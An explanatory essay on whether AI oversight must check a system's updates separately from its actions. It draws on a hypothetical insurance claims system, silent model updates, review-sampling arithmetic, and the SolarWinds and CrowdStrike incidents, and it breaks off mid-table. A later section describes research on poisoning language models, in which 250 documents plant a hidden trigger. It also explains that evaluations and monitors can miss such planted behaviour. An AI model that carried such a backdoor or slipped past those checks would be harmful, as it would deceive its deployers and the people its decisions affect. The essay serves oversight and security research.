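# Overseeing an AI system's actions and overseeing its updates: one mechanism or two?

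## Overseeing what an AI system does and how it is changed

Most accounts of human oversight of AI concern what a system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. But the system may change while they monitor it. The developer, which trains the model, may retrain it. The deployer, which uses the system and is responsible for the results, may rewrite its instructions. A cloud company that runs the model may move it to different hardware. Any one of these changes can alter thousands of later decisions, and the people monitoring those decisions may never learn of it.

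Action oversight means checking, approving, monitoring or stopping what a deployed system does. Update oversight means checking, approving, recording or reversing changes to the system itself. It is an open question whether updates need a separate mechanism, or whether overseeing actions well enough makes one unnecessary.

The division between actions and updates is independent of another division, based on timing. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for operational measures before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" for what happens afterwards or at the level of governance. Both can apply to actions and to updates. An insurer can block a payment before it goes out or audit it a month later, and it can test a new model version before release or investigate one that is already live.

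### An insurer's claims system

Suppose a home insurer lets an AI system handle claims. The system reads the claim form, the photographs and the policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the file to a human adjuster. This is not far from current practice. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) reports that the use of AI in reviewing health insurance claims is growing. August 2026 materials from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, record a presentation on how governance may have to change as AI moves from predictive tools, which score or flag claims, to systems that act. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*, by Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues, explains that the association planned to test a tool for evaluating insurers' AI in twelve states between March and September 2026.

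A supervisor can use the claim file to check whether a decision was right, because that depends on the policy, the burst pipe and the sum. The file is little help in checking whether the system is still the one that was approved. For that, the supervisor needs a record of versions, or a comparison between the system's behaviour today and its behaviour at approval. Neither check can replace the other, because a system that nobody approved may decide a claim correctly, and an unaltered one may repeat a mistake it has made since its first day.

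A rule can govern how a decision is made without governing updates to the AI model involved. *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) reports that bill A5494 would forbid insurers to let AI make the final decision to deny a homeowner, auto or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. The prohibition would apply whichever version of the model made the recommendation. If an update made the recommendations worse, the safeguard would be the person who signs the denial, who would have to notice the change.

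An approval can also become outdated when people start using an unchanged system differently, which a log of updates would not record. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes how staff come to defer to a tool that their company introduced as an adviser, until the human sign-off is a formality.

### What can change after approval

An insurer approves a system made of several parts, only one of which is the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds.

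| Part | A change in the claims system | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained model replaces the old one | Developer, or the deployer if it trains or runs its own copy |
| System prompt: standing instructions that precede any user's message | A new sentence tells the model to refer all roof claims to an adjuster | Deployer, sometimes with further instructions from the developer |
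| Serving settings: the software, hardware, routing and defaults that deliver the answers | At busy hours the service sends some claims to a smaller model | Developer or cloud host |
| Filters | A new classifier blocks messages that mention injuries | Developer, cloud host or deployer |
| Tools and reference documents | The payment tool gets a higher limit | Deployer and its software suppliers |
| Stored memory | Notes on past claims build up and affect later ones | Deployer sets the rules, and daily use fills the store |
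| The monitor | The model that picks decisions for human review gets a new version | Whoever runs the monitor, and the developer of the model inside it |

Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that governance rules apply mainly to a model's weights, while many changes after release happen in the parts around them. They define a silent update as a publicly undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. In a survey of nine developers that sell access to their models and seven hosting companies, they found that one model name can cover rather different systems. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service lacks. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs an open OpenAI model, but Groq, which runs the same weights, does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's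 cloud listed it until September. The name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while its Chinese developer made ten documented releases under it.

A deployer can partly protect itself by version pinning, which means staying on one named version until it decides to switch. Five of the nine developers documented a version name that customers can pin. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. The survey covers only what companies make public, and a single rater did the scoring, so this result is little evidence about the developers' internal records. Technical obstacles do not seem to be the reason, since Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a content hash (a fingerprint computed from the files), which a customer can note and later use to check that the files have not changed.

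Customers can also look for changes from the outside. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a hypothesis test to decide from a model's answers at two dates whether its parameters were the same at both. The test does not require judging whether the answers were good. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applied a test of this kind to the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word. The researchers queried 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive among both open and closed models. They had no ground truth for those services, so they counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above the running average. Such an alarm would show the insurer that something had changed, but not which part or whether claimants were worse off.

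How much the insurer can do about a change depends on who runs the model. If the insurer runs its own copy, it chooses the release date, sets the tests and can roll back to the earlier version. If a supplier hosts the model, the insurer may be able to do none of this. In *Governing Supply Chains for AI Systems*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kostakis Bouzoukas argues that a company should regard such a dependency as not yet controlled unless it has advance notice of changes and a quick way to reverse them. To the objection that this is ordinary vendor risk management, he replies that the usual reviews assume the buyer controls the timing of releases and can reproduce failures in its own environment, which may not be true of a hosted model.

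### Why evidence belongs to a version

Suppose the insurer's reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen actions of the claims system and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. In general, if n reviews find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996).

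The bound depends on its assumptions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists them for the simple case: independent cases from the mix that the system will meet in use, an accurate judge of what counts as a failure, and a fixed configuration. Each is doubtful here. Claims from a single storm resemble one another, so 3,000 of them may carry much less information than 3,000 unrelated ones. A reviewer may approve a wrong refusal because it looks plausible. An update changes the configuration, and the new version's failure rate is unknown because all 3,000 reviews were of the old one.

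Zhao counts the system prompt, filters, caching and routing as part of the configuration, along with the weights, and would give the judge and its scoring rules their own version numbers. A stricter judge raises the measured failure rate even when the system has not changed. If the insurer's monitor is itself an AI model, updating it can suddenly make the claims system look better or worse.

Differences between versions can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an experiment in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The measure was strict, since stray formatting around the code was enough to fail. But the change would still have broken a product that fed the code straight into another program.

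Safety engineers have long worked under this restriction when they argue that a component is "proven in use" on the strength of its service record. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes one recommendation for the two highest safety levels: a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of changes, including minor ones. Without that documentation, even a long service record is weak evidence, because nobody can tell which version of the component it covers.

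Evidence gathered before an update can still be useful afterwards. Software reliability research has methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next, as Zhao notes, though some argument has to connect the two versions. An insurer can make that argument if it can show that only the wording of its letters changed, but not if it knows only that something changed. Good records of updates therefore protect the value of earlier reviews, so even someone who cares only about actions has a reason to keep such records.

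Frequent change also limits how much reviewers can learn about each version. At 200 reviews a day, 3,000 reviews take 15 days. If a new version arrives every month, each version gets at most about 6,000 reviews, and the bound cannot fall below 0.05% even if reviewers find no problems.

### How long a rare fault survives review

Now suppose an update introduces a fault that affects 1 action in 20,000. The system takes 10,000 actions a day, so the fault occurs about once every two days. Staff review a random 2% of actions, or 200 a day, so they see an average of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 faulty actions a day. On average, the first one reaches a reviewer after about 100 days, by which time about 50 have occurred. The wait can be much longer. There is a 37% chance that no reviewer has seen the fault after 100 days, and a 5% chance that none has after 300 days, by which time about 150 faulty actions have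 occurred.

The earlier 3,000 clean reviews don't protect against this fault, even if the insurer repeats them on the new version. They only rule out rates above 0.1%, and this fault's rate is 0.005%, one-twentieth of that.

The number of people a fault affects before a reviewer sees it depends on the share of actions reviewed, assuming the reviewer recognises the fault on sight. Because reviewers see one action in fifty, a fault would occur about 50 times before a reviewer saw it, however rare it is. Rarer faults take longer to find, while a fault in 1 action out of 100 would usually come to light on the first day. Whether 50 is tolerable depends on the action. The insurer can reverse a wrong refusal with an apology and a late payment, but may never recover money it has paid to a fraudster.

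A check before release is not automatically better. An acceptance test, in which a deployer tests a new version before using it, would have about a 5% chance of including at least one case of this fault if it drew 1,000 past claims at random. But faults in a test harm no claimant, so the insurer can use a far larger sample. A sample of 60,000 archived claims would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty case, although somebody would still have to spot it. Testers who know what the update changed can also pick cases that the change is likely to affect. Zhao separates debug testing, which targets hard and suspicious cases, from acceptance testing, which imitates ordinary use to estimate how often failures will happen. If the update changed how the system handles flood exclusions, a few hundred awkward flood claims may expose faults that a random sample would miss. Testers need a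 description of the change to pick cases this way, and a silent update comes without one.

Acceptance tests have a drawback too. In Zhao's made-up example, a customer-support system may go live only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The version fails, though it may well be good enough, and the company must test more or wait.

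### Separate checks, separate people, separate institutions

People who call for distinct mechanisms may have different arrangements in mind. The insurer could have the same small team run two separate procedures, one for sampling decisions and another for approving updates. It could go further and appoint separate people, so that those who want the new version released are not those who approve it. Or separate institutions could be responsible, with the developer issuing an update and an outside auditor or a regulator judging it.

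Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a set of roles, and one person may hold several. Their example is a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool, overrides its errors and reports the pattern of errors to the people who can retrain the tool. Separating the roles further is not always an improvement. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

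With a hosted model, oversight is split between institutions without anyone having planned it. The developer controls the updates and the insurer sees the actions, but they don't share this information with each other. Contracts can make outside checking even harder. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, one explicitly and the others through clauses on competing products that could extend to it.

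How separate the two mechanisms would be matters to the dispute, because a person can hold without contradiction that updates need their own test but not their own regulator.

### Does an update need its own gate?

Chishti and colleagues think so, and want the deployer to decide whether a new version goes into use. Tools that detect drift in a model's output already exist, but they argue that "detection alone is not governance" because somebody must still decide which changes matter, how much deviation is tolerable and what happens when a limit is passed. The deployer would write down what the model must do, group its tests by risk and block a new version that falls short in any group, however good its overall score. For a coding assistant, they suggest requiring a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting every time and no security violations. Their trial used only 25 prompts,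 each run three to five times on Claude models. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took to suggest an unannounced change. With so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain it just as well.

The general argument for a gate is that one check protects every later action before anyone is hurt. But gates have let bad updates through. SolarWinds distributed a signed update that contained an intruder's code, and the ChatGPT update of April 2025 passed its developer's tests. A gate also delays urgent repairs, and a deployer can hardly check changes it isn't told about.

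The opposing view is that updates matter only through actions, so any harm from an update will show up in what the system does. On this view, the money should go on watching actions, which the deployer can see whatever the developer chooses to disclose. The nearest named defenders are Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, who urged regulators of medical AI to concentrate on continuous monitoring "and less on articulating ex-ante plans for future algorithm changes", though they did not propose dropping such plans altogether. They held that the central risks come from features such as drift in the relation between data and outcome, or a shift in the kind of patients a system sees, which can affect a frozen model too. In the insurer's case, building costs could rise or a new type of storm could arrive without any update for a gate to inspect.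 But they also warned, in a statement that Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown* reprinted, that subtle and often unrecognised updates to a model's parameters can cause large and costly mistakes.

In a related debate about models and their uses, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that safety is a property of the model itself in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their position favours safeguards at the point of use. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Neither paper is about updates as such.

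The weak point of overseeing actions alone is the delay shown in the worked example. An automated monitor that checked all 10,000 actions a day, instead of 200, would nearly eliminate the delay if it recognised the fault. But the monitor would also have to stay unchanged, or somebody would have to oversee its updates, in which case oversight would no longer rely on actions alone.

A third group wants two distinct mechanisms, each able to trigger the other. Financial auditors already work this way, relying on past tests of what a control does only while evidence about changes supports them. PCAOB's *AS 2201* is the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls over financial reporting. It allows an auditor who has tested an automated control to skip the test the following year on two conditions. The company's general controls over changing programs, getting access to them and running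 the computers must still work, and the auditor must keep testing those. The auditor must also confirm that nobody has altered the automated control in the meantime. Changes to data matter too, because a program that calculates interest depends on its table of rates. Even when these conditions are met, the auditor must eventually establish a new baseline.

Proposals for AI follow a similar pattern. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a full re-evaluation after a marked shift in a model's capabilities or refusals, new documentation after measurable drift in its answers, and a logged disclosure after any change to parts such as the system prompt or filters. They concede that developers might tune their models to the reference tests while the models drift in areas the tests don't cover. Erpenbach would allow the original approval to be reopened when a supplier makes a material update. In Gaube and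 colleagues' framework, review can instead prompt changes, because front-line reviewers who see a problem report it to the people who can retrain the system.

With a link in both directions, the insurer might review 20% of actions for the first weeks after each update, and freeze or roll back updates when reviewers find a cluster of errors. The higher review rate would cut the average number of faulty actions before the first reviewed one from 50 to 5, but the insurer can only apply it if it knows that an update has happened. According to the PCAOB standard, the auditors' shortcut works especially well for purchased software whose vendor does not let anyone modify the source code. An insurer that rents a hosted model is in nearly the opposite position, because the vendor can change the program at any time and the insurer may have no way to see the change.

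## SolarWinds: a signed update that carried an intruder's code

Customers receive an update to packaged software as a file they can keep, test and compare with the previous version. An insurer that rents a hosted model receives no such file. But having the file did not protect the customers of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 intruders added code to Orion's updates before SolarWinds signed and released them. Customers installed the updates as usual, and it took about nine months for one of them to find the code.

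### From the build system to the customers

Programmers write readable source code, and a build system turns it into the program that customers run. According to SolarWinds' May 2021 report, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders altered the automated build system so that it added their code while assembling Orion, and left Orion's source code unchanged. A programmer who reread every line of the source would therefore not have found the intruders' code.

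The intruders prepared for months before inserting their back door. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. The company later found signs of access at least nine months before October 2019, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, also puts the start as early as January 2019. In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. From 20 February 2020 the build system inserted a back door that investigators named SUNBURST, and SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June. In June the intruders removed their code from the build system, still unnoticed by the company. The US government attributes the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Russia denied involvement (Fox, *U.S. still unraveling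 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, Associated Press, 2021).

The number of organisations hit depends on whether one counts those that received the compromised update or those the intruders broke into. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. SolarWinds says that at most 18,000 could have been vulnerable, and estimates that the intruders broke into fewer than 100. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it, and others ran Orion on a server without the internet access that the back door needed. The estimate of fewer than 100 is based on a sample of DNS records (the look-ups by which computers find each other's addresses), and it comes from a company with an interest in a low number. Still, it is close to the White House's count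 in February 2021, which Fox gives as at least nine government agencies and about 100 private companies.

FireEye, a security company that ran Orion on its own network, was the first to trace the intrusion to the updates. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that in late November 2020 his staff looked into an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but the employee had not registered this one. More than 100 people then worked on the investigation. After running out of other leads on how the intruders had got in, they took apart the whole SolarWinds platform and found the implant in the Orion updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and the public on 13 December.

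### What the signature proved

The altered component carried SolarWinds' digital signature, as FireEye noted in its first report on the campaign. To sign a file, a developer computes its hash, or fingerprint, and combines it with a secret key. The customer's computer computes the fingerprint again and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed since signing.

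A successful check therefore shows that the holder of SolarWinds' key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that SolarWinds meant to ship everything in it. The intruders added their back door before SolarWinds signed the update, so the signature was genuine and protected the back door from alteration on the way to customers, as it did the rest of Orion.

Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who had become SolarWinds' chief executive about seven weeks before the hearing, told the Senate that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate" (*Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, 2021). Code signing is still useful because it stops an attacker who swaps the file on a download site. But a signature is evidence about the last stage of the update pipeline, and a customer who treats it as approval of the whole pipeline is relying on stages that nobody has checked.

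### Records of how software is made

The safeguards that gained attention after SolarWinds are meant to provide evidence about the earlier stages. Provenance is a record of who built a piece of software, by what process and from what source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for securing the supply chain, the route from programmer to customer. Its *Build* track grades provenance records by how hard they are to forge.

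| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build platform generates and signs | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened platform, where one build cannot influence another and the build steps cannot reach the key that signs the record | Tampering during the build |

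Attackers tampered with SolarWinds' software during the build, and only level 3 is aimed at that kind of attack. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* uses the case as its example of an attack on the build process, and claims only that the higher levels make it harder for an attacker to forge the record and to stay in the system. It also concedes that SLSA has no solution for a malicious producer of closed-source software. The record gives no protection unless the customer, or someone acting for them, checks it.

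Reproducible builds go further because they test the result directly. A fully deterministic build process produces exactly the same file from the same source code every time, so any difference between two builds needs an explanation. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate user credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same alteration in all three to avoid detection. The protection depends on how separate the environments are, since one administrator with access to all of them would undo most of it. The comparison also doesn't help if the intruder changes the source code, because all three builds then contain the same bad code and match.

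A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a customer can use these lists to find which of its products contain that component. A list would probably not have exposed SUNBURST, because the malicious code was inside one of Orion's own components, which would have been listed under its expected name.

Two attacks in 2026 showed that malicious code can carry valid provenance, even at the highest level. On 11 May attackers used the release pipeline of TanStack, a popular set of web-programming tools, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious packages with valid provenance on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported that the provenance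 records met SLSA's level 3. On 1 June an attacker who had taken over a Red Hat employee's account similarly compromised at least 32 packages. The official pipeline had built these packages, so "the certificate was accurate", as Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, put it.

Provenance therefore has the same limitation as a signature, but at an earlier stage: it can accurately record that the right build system produced a package even when an attacker controls what goes into the build. SLSA has a separate track for source code, which covers how changes are accepted. More encouragingly, StepSecurity's automated analyser detected the TanStack attack by examining the packages themselves, regardless of their provenance. Kurmi's warning appeared the same day as the packages, whereas Orion's customers had waited nine months.

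### The federal rules and the SEC's case

The US government responded to this kind of risk by requiring federal agencies to collect a form from their software suppliers attesting to secure development practices. On 23 January 2026, Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, rescinded the two White House budget office memos that had imposed the requirement, calling the processes "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies to match their own risks, but the form and the component lists are now optional. The administration had earlier dropped a plan to write the form into procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

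Some of the criticism is fair. An attestation is a supplier's word about its own practices, and a sincere one from SolarWinds in March 2020 would not have mentioned intruders the company didn't know about. But a supplier that has to vouch for its build system has a reason to look at it. Vought's memo also says that an agency asking a cloud supplier for a component list should ask for a list of what is in the live production environment. This matters for hosted AI because what a supplier is running now may differ from what it shipped.

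The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) reports that a court dismissed most of the allegations in July 2024, leaving a narrow set of fraud claims about the company's cybersecurity disclosures. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped those too, "with prejudice", which means that it cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. Because the remaining claims concerned what SolarWinds told investors, even a trial might have done little to clarify how well a company must protect its build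 system.

### Signing and tracing an AI model

Much of an AI system is ordinary software. The system prompt is a text file, the filters and serving software are programs, and a deployer or developer can sign them, record their provenance and compare versions line by line. Many silent updates happen in these parts, so existing safeguards would address much of what Abraham and Bucknall worry about, if companies applied them.

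Model weights can be signed like any other files, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body behind SLSA, has published a method for doing so. If the insurer with the AI claims system runs its own copy of a model, it can check the signature and fingerprint each morning to confirm that the weights are still the ones it approved. Verification is harder when a supplier hosts the model. The supplier could publish a fingerprint, as Replicate does, but the insurer would have to trust that the fingerprint belongs to the model answering its queries.

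The insurer cannot open the file and look for the equivalent of SUNBURST. FireEye's analysts could translate Orion back into instructions that a specialist can follow, and once they reached the implant they could see what it was for. A model's weights are billions of numbers with no such translation. Researchers can identify some of what goes on inside a model, but they have no procedure that lists everything it would do. Comparing versions is not much help either. A comparison of source code shows which lines a programmer changed, but retraining a model in full shifts nearly all its numbers a little, so comparing the weights shows only that retraining took place.

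Reproducible builds are also hard to apply to AI models. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. On most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last decimal place. A large training run spreads its sums over thousands of chips, which may not add them in the same order twice, and the small differences build up over many steps. Developers can force a fixed order, though this makes training somewhat slower, but a checker would also need the same data, software and a comparable set of machines. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a leading model, and training it three times, as SolarWinds builds Orion three times, would triple the cost.

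Partial checks look more feasible. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They could follow the original procedure exactly because Pythia's makers had published the code, the intermediate versions and the state of the training software. An auditor with the same materials could repeat one stretch of a run and check whether the result was close to the recorded one. This is a weaker standard than requiring an identical result, and someone would have to decide how large a difference to allow.

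Even repeating the training exactly would not reveal a fault in the training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text the models trained on. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, cautioned that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

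A developer that unknowingly trained on such documents could honestly sign the weights and publish an accurate provenance record, and anyone who repeated the training would plant the trigger again. This is a worse form of the TanStack problem, because a reviewer can at least read a malicious package. Once somebody identified the bad documents, people could still use the record to find which models had trained on them. In AI, provenance therefore cannot certify that a model is free of planted behaviour, and is mainly a way to limit who can change what and to trace the consequences afterwards.

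### Would watching behaviour have been enough?

FireEye found the intrusion by monitoring its own network, where it followed up an alert about a phone. Such alerts usually mean nothing. No check on the updates had caught the intrusion. The signature was valid, the source code was clean, and SolarWinds' own staff had missed the test run and everything after it. Anyone who thinks that overseeing actions is sufficient can fairly cite this case.

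But the alert came about eight months after the first compromised release, and the intruders had by then spent several months inside FireEye, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. Other victims, including the Department of Justice, lost more. The department believes that the intruders had access to staff email for 234 days, from about 7 May to 27 December 2020. They got into accounts at 27 US Attorneys' offices, including those of at least 80% of the staff in New York's four districts, and the department assumes that they could read every message and attachment. GAO found that agencies' uneven records limited the evidence investigators could collect, so some of the damage may never come to light.

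That access continued for two weeks after FireEye publicly disclosed the back door. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy had meanwhile activated a kill switch that stopped SUNBURST from operating, but Mandia acknowledged that it did not remove intruders from networks they had already entered. Disabling a bad update does not reverse what people have done with it, and an intelligence service keeps whatever it has learned from the emails it read.

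It also took an unusual customer to notice the intrusion: FireEye, which investigates break-ins for a living. Mandia testified that the other victims did not know until law enforcement or a business partner told them. The Washington Times (2021) reported Senator Mark Warner's complaint that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity apparatus had missed the intrusion. Anne Neuberger, the White House official in charge of the response, explained that intelligence agencies largely have "no visibility into private-sector networks". Most deployers of AI are more like the other victims than like FireEye.

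SolarWinds later reviewed its support records and found two earlier customer cases that it believes may have been related to SUNBURST. In the first, SolarWinds, the customer and two outside security firms investigated suspicious activity together but did not find the cause. If the case was related, people had noticed the intruder's behaviour but could not trace it to the update. FireEye got further because it also took the update apart. Its alert had revealed an intruder at one company, but FireEye could warn SolarWinds' other customers only after it examined Orion and found how the intruder had got in.

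Every copy of the affected versions contained the back door, so an investigator who could recognise it needed to examine only one. If the intruders broke into 100 of the 18,000 customers that downloaded the update, an investigator who instead inspected randomly chosen customers' networks would have had to check about 530 for a 95% chance of including one victim. This also suggests that a staged rollout to a few hundred customers might well have turned up nothing. The sampling calculation for the insurer's claims system assumed a fault that occurs at a steady rate, but an attacker chooses the targets and the moment, and may leave everyone else's system working perfectly for months.

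For AI models the comparison is less favourable to update oversight, because nobody can yet take a model apart as FireEye took apart Orion. Testing is a substitute, but Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can miss a planted behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions. Monitoring can also miss it until someone uses the trigger. Monitoring is still more necessary than it was for Orion, since some planted behaviour will get through any check on updates. Control of the training pipeline is also more valuable, because behaviour planted there is so hard to find later.

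The customers who came off best ran Orion on a server without internet access. They installed the same signed update as everyone else, but the back door could not reach its operators. These customers didn't need to suspect SolarWinds or know how to read machine code. Orion could do its job without the internet, as Ramakrishna told the Senate, so the restriction caused them little trouble. An insurer can also restrict its claims system, for instance by capping what it may pay without a human signature. But the system has to read strangers' documents and send out money to be useful, so it can never be as isolated as those servers were.

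## CrowdStrike: a faulty update to a monitoring tool

FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion by watching its own network. Many organisations buy software for that job, and Falcon, made by the security company CrowdStrike, is among the most widely used. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty Falcon update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Nobody had attacked the company. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected machines at 8.5 million. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, 2024), but airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres depended on them. At a hearing two months later, Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

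### Twenty values and a rule about the twenty-first

Falcon's sensor is a program on each machine that looks for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of the program, and 10 to 12 times a day it sends out small files of detection settings, which it calls Rapid Response Content.

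CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to version 7.11 of the sensor, released in February 2024. That version introduced a type of rule for catching attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The rule type defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm while every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up the value. On 19 July, one new rule set a specific condition in that field. The sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

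Several checks missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that validates each file before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it checked the file against the definition and not against the code that would read it. The sensor had no check against reading past the end of the list. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the July rules because it trusted the validator, a stress test in March and four earlier successful releases. None of those releases had used the 21st field, so their success was not evidence that the field would work.

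CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, but machines that could not start properly could not fetch the replacement. At first, somebody had to restart each one by hand and delete the file. An automated repair followed on 22 July, and CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that about 99% of sensors were online again by 29 July.

### Settings that did not count as code

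CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor program in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to Rapid Response Content, which went to all customers at once. A customer who had stayed a version behind still received the July file, and its machines crashed unless their sensor version was older than 7.11.

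Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told the House committee that content updates had "not previously been treated as code" because they were only configuration information. The file did contain only configuration information, but a settings file can make a program run parts of its code that nobody has tested. The bug was already in the code, and the staged rollout in February had not caught it. Microsoft's certification tests had also missed it, since they use whatever settings files are current at the time. CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 new files a day, so the combination of code and settings that Microsoft certified would soon have been out of date.

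CrowdStrike fully tested its machine-learning models because they were part of the sensor program, but it did not fully test the rules beside them. Developers and deployers of AI treat filters and system prompts as settings too, which leaves the governance gap that Abraham and Bucknall pointed out. If the insurer adds a phrase to its filter's blocklist, the change can affect every claim from then on, but the model's version number stays the same.

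Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other firms, has had this kind of failure with an AI system. Its machine-learning model scores each visit to a website for signs that the visitor is a bot. Every five minutes, an automatic process regenerates the list of traits that the model considers and sends it to the whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this list with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The list outgrew a limit of 200 entries, which crashed software that routed customers' traffic. Engineers had been introducing the database change gradually, but that did not contain the damage because each faulty list still went to the whole network.

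Some exemptions are unavoidable, since nobody can run a full evaluation for every corrected typo. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, the AI policy non-profit The Future Society proposes requiring a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that add capabilities or features, allowing lighter checks or none for minor updates, and encouraging safety updates. It examined 143 updates from five AI developers and judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

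The proposal cites CrowdStrike as a warning, but the July file might well have qualified for the lightest treatment because it was small, routine and meant to improve security. Exempting updates by purpose assumes that they will do what their makers intend, which is what is in doubt. A safer test is how many systems an update reaches at once and how hard it would be to undo. By that test, the July file needed some of the closest checking.

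### How a staged rollout works

In a staged rollout, the developer first installs the update on its own machines, then on a small share of customers' machines. It waits, compares those machines with the rest, and either widens the release or rolls it back. The method combines the two kinds of oversight, because the decision about the update depends on what the updated machines do.

The table shows when each stage would have started if CrowdStrike had released the July file in four stages, waiting either 30 minutes or two hours between them. It treats the 8.5 million machines that crashed as the whole group receiving the file.

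| Share of machines | Machines with the update | Start, 30-minute waits | Start, two-hour waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85,000 | 0:00 | 0:00 |
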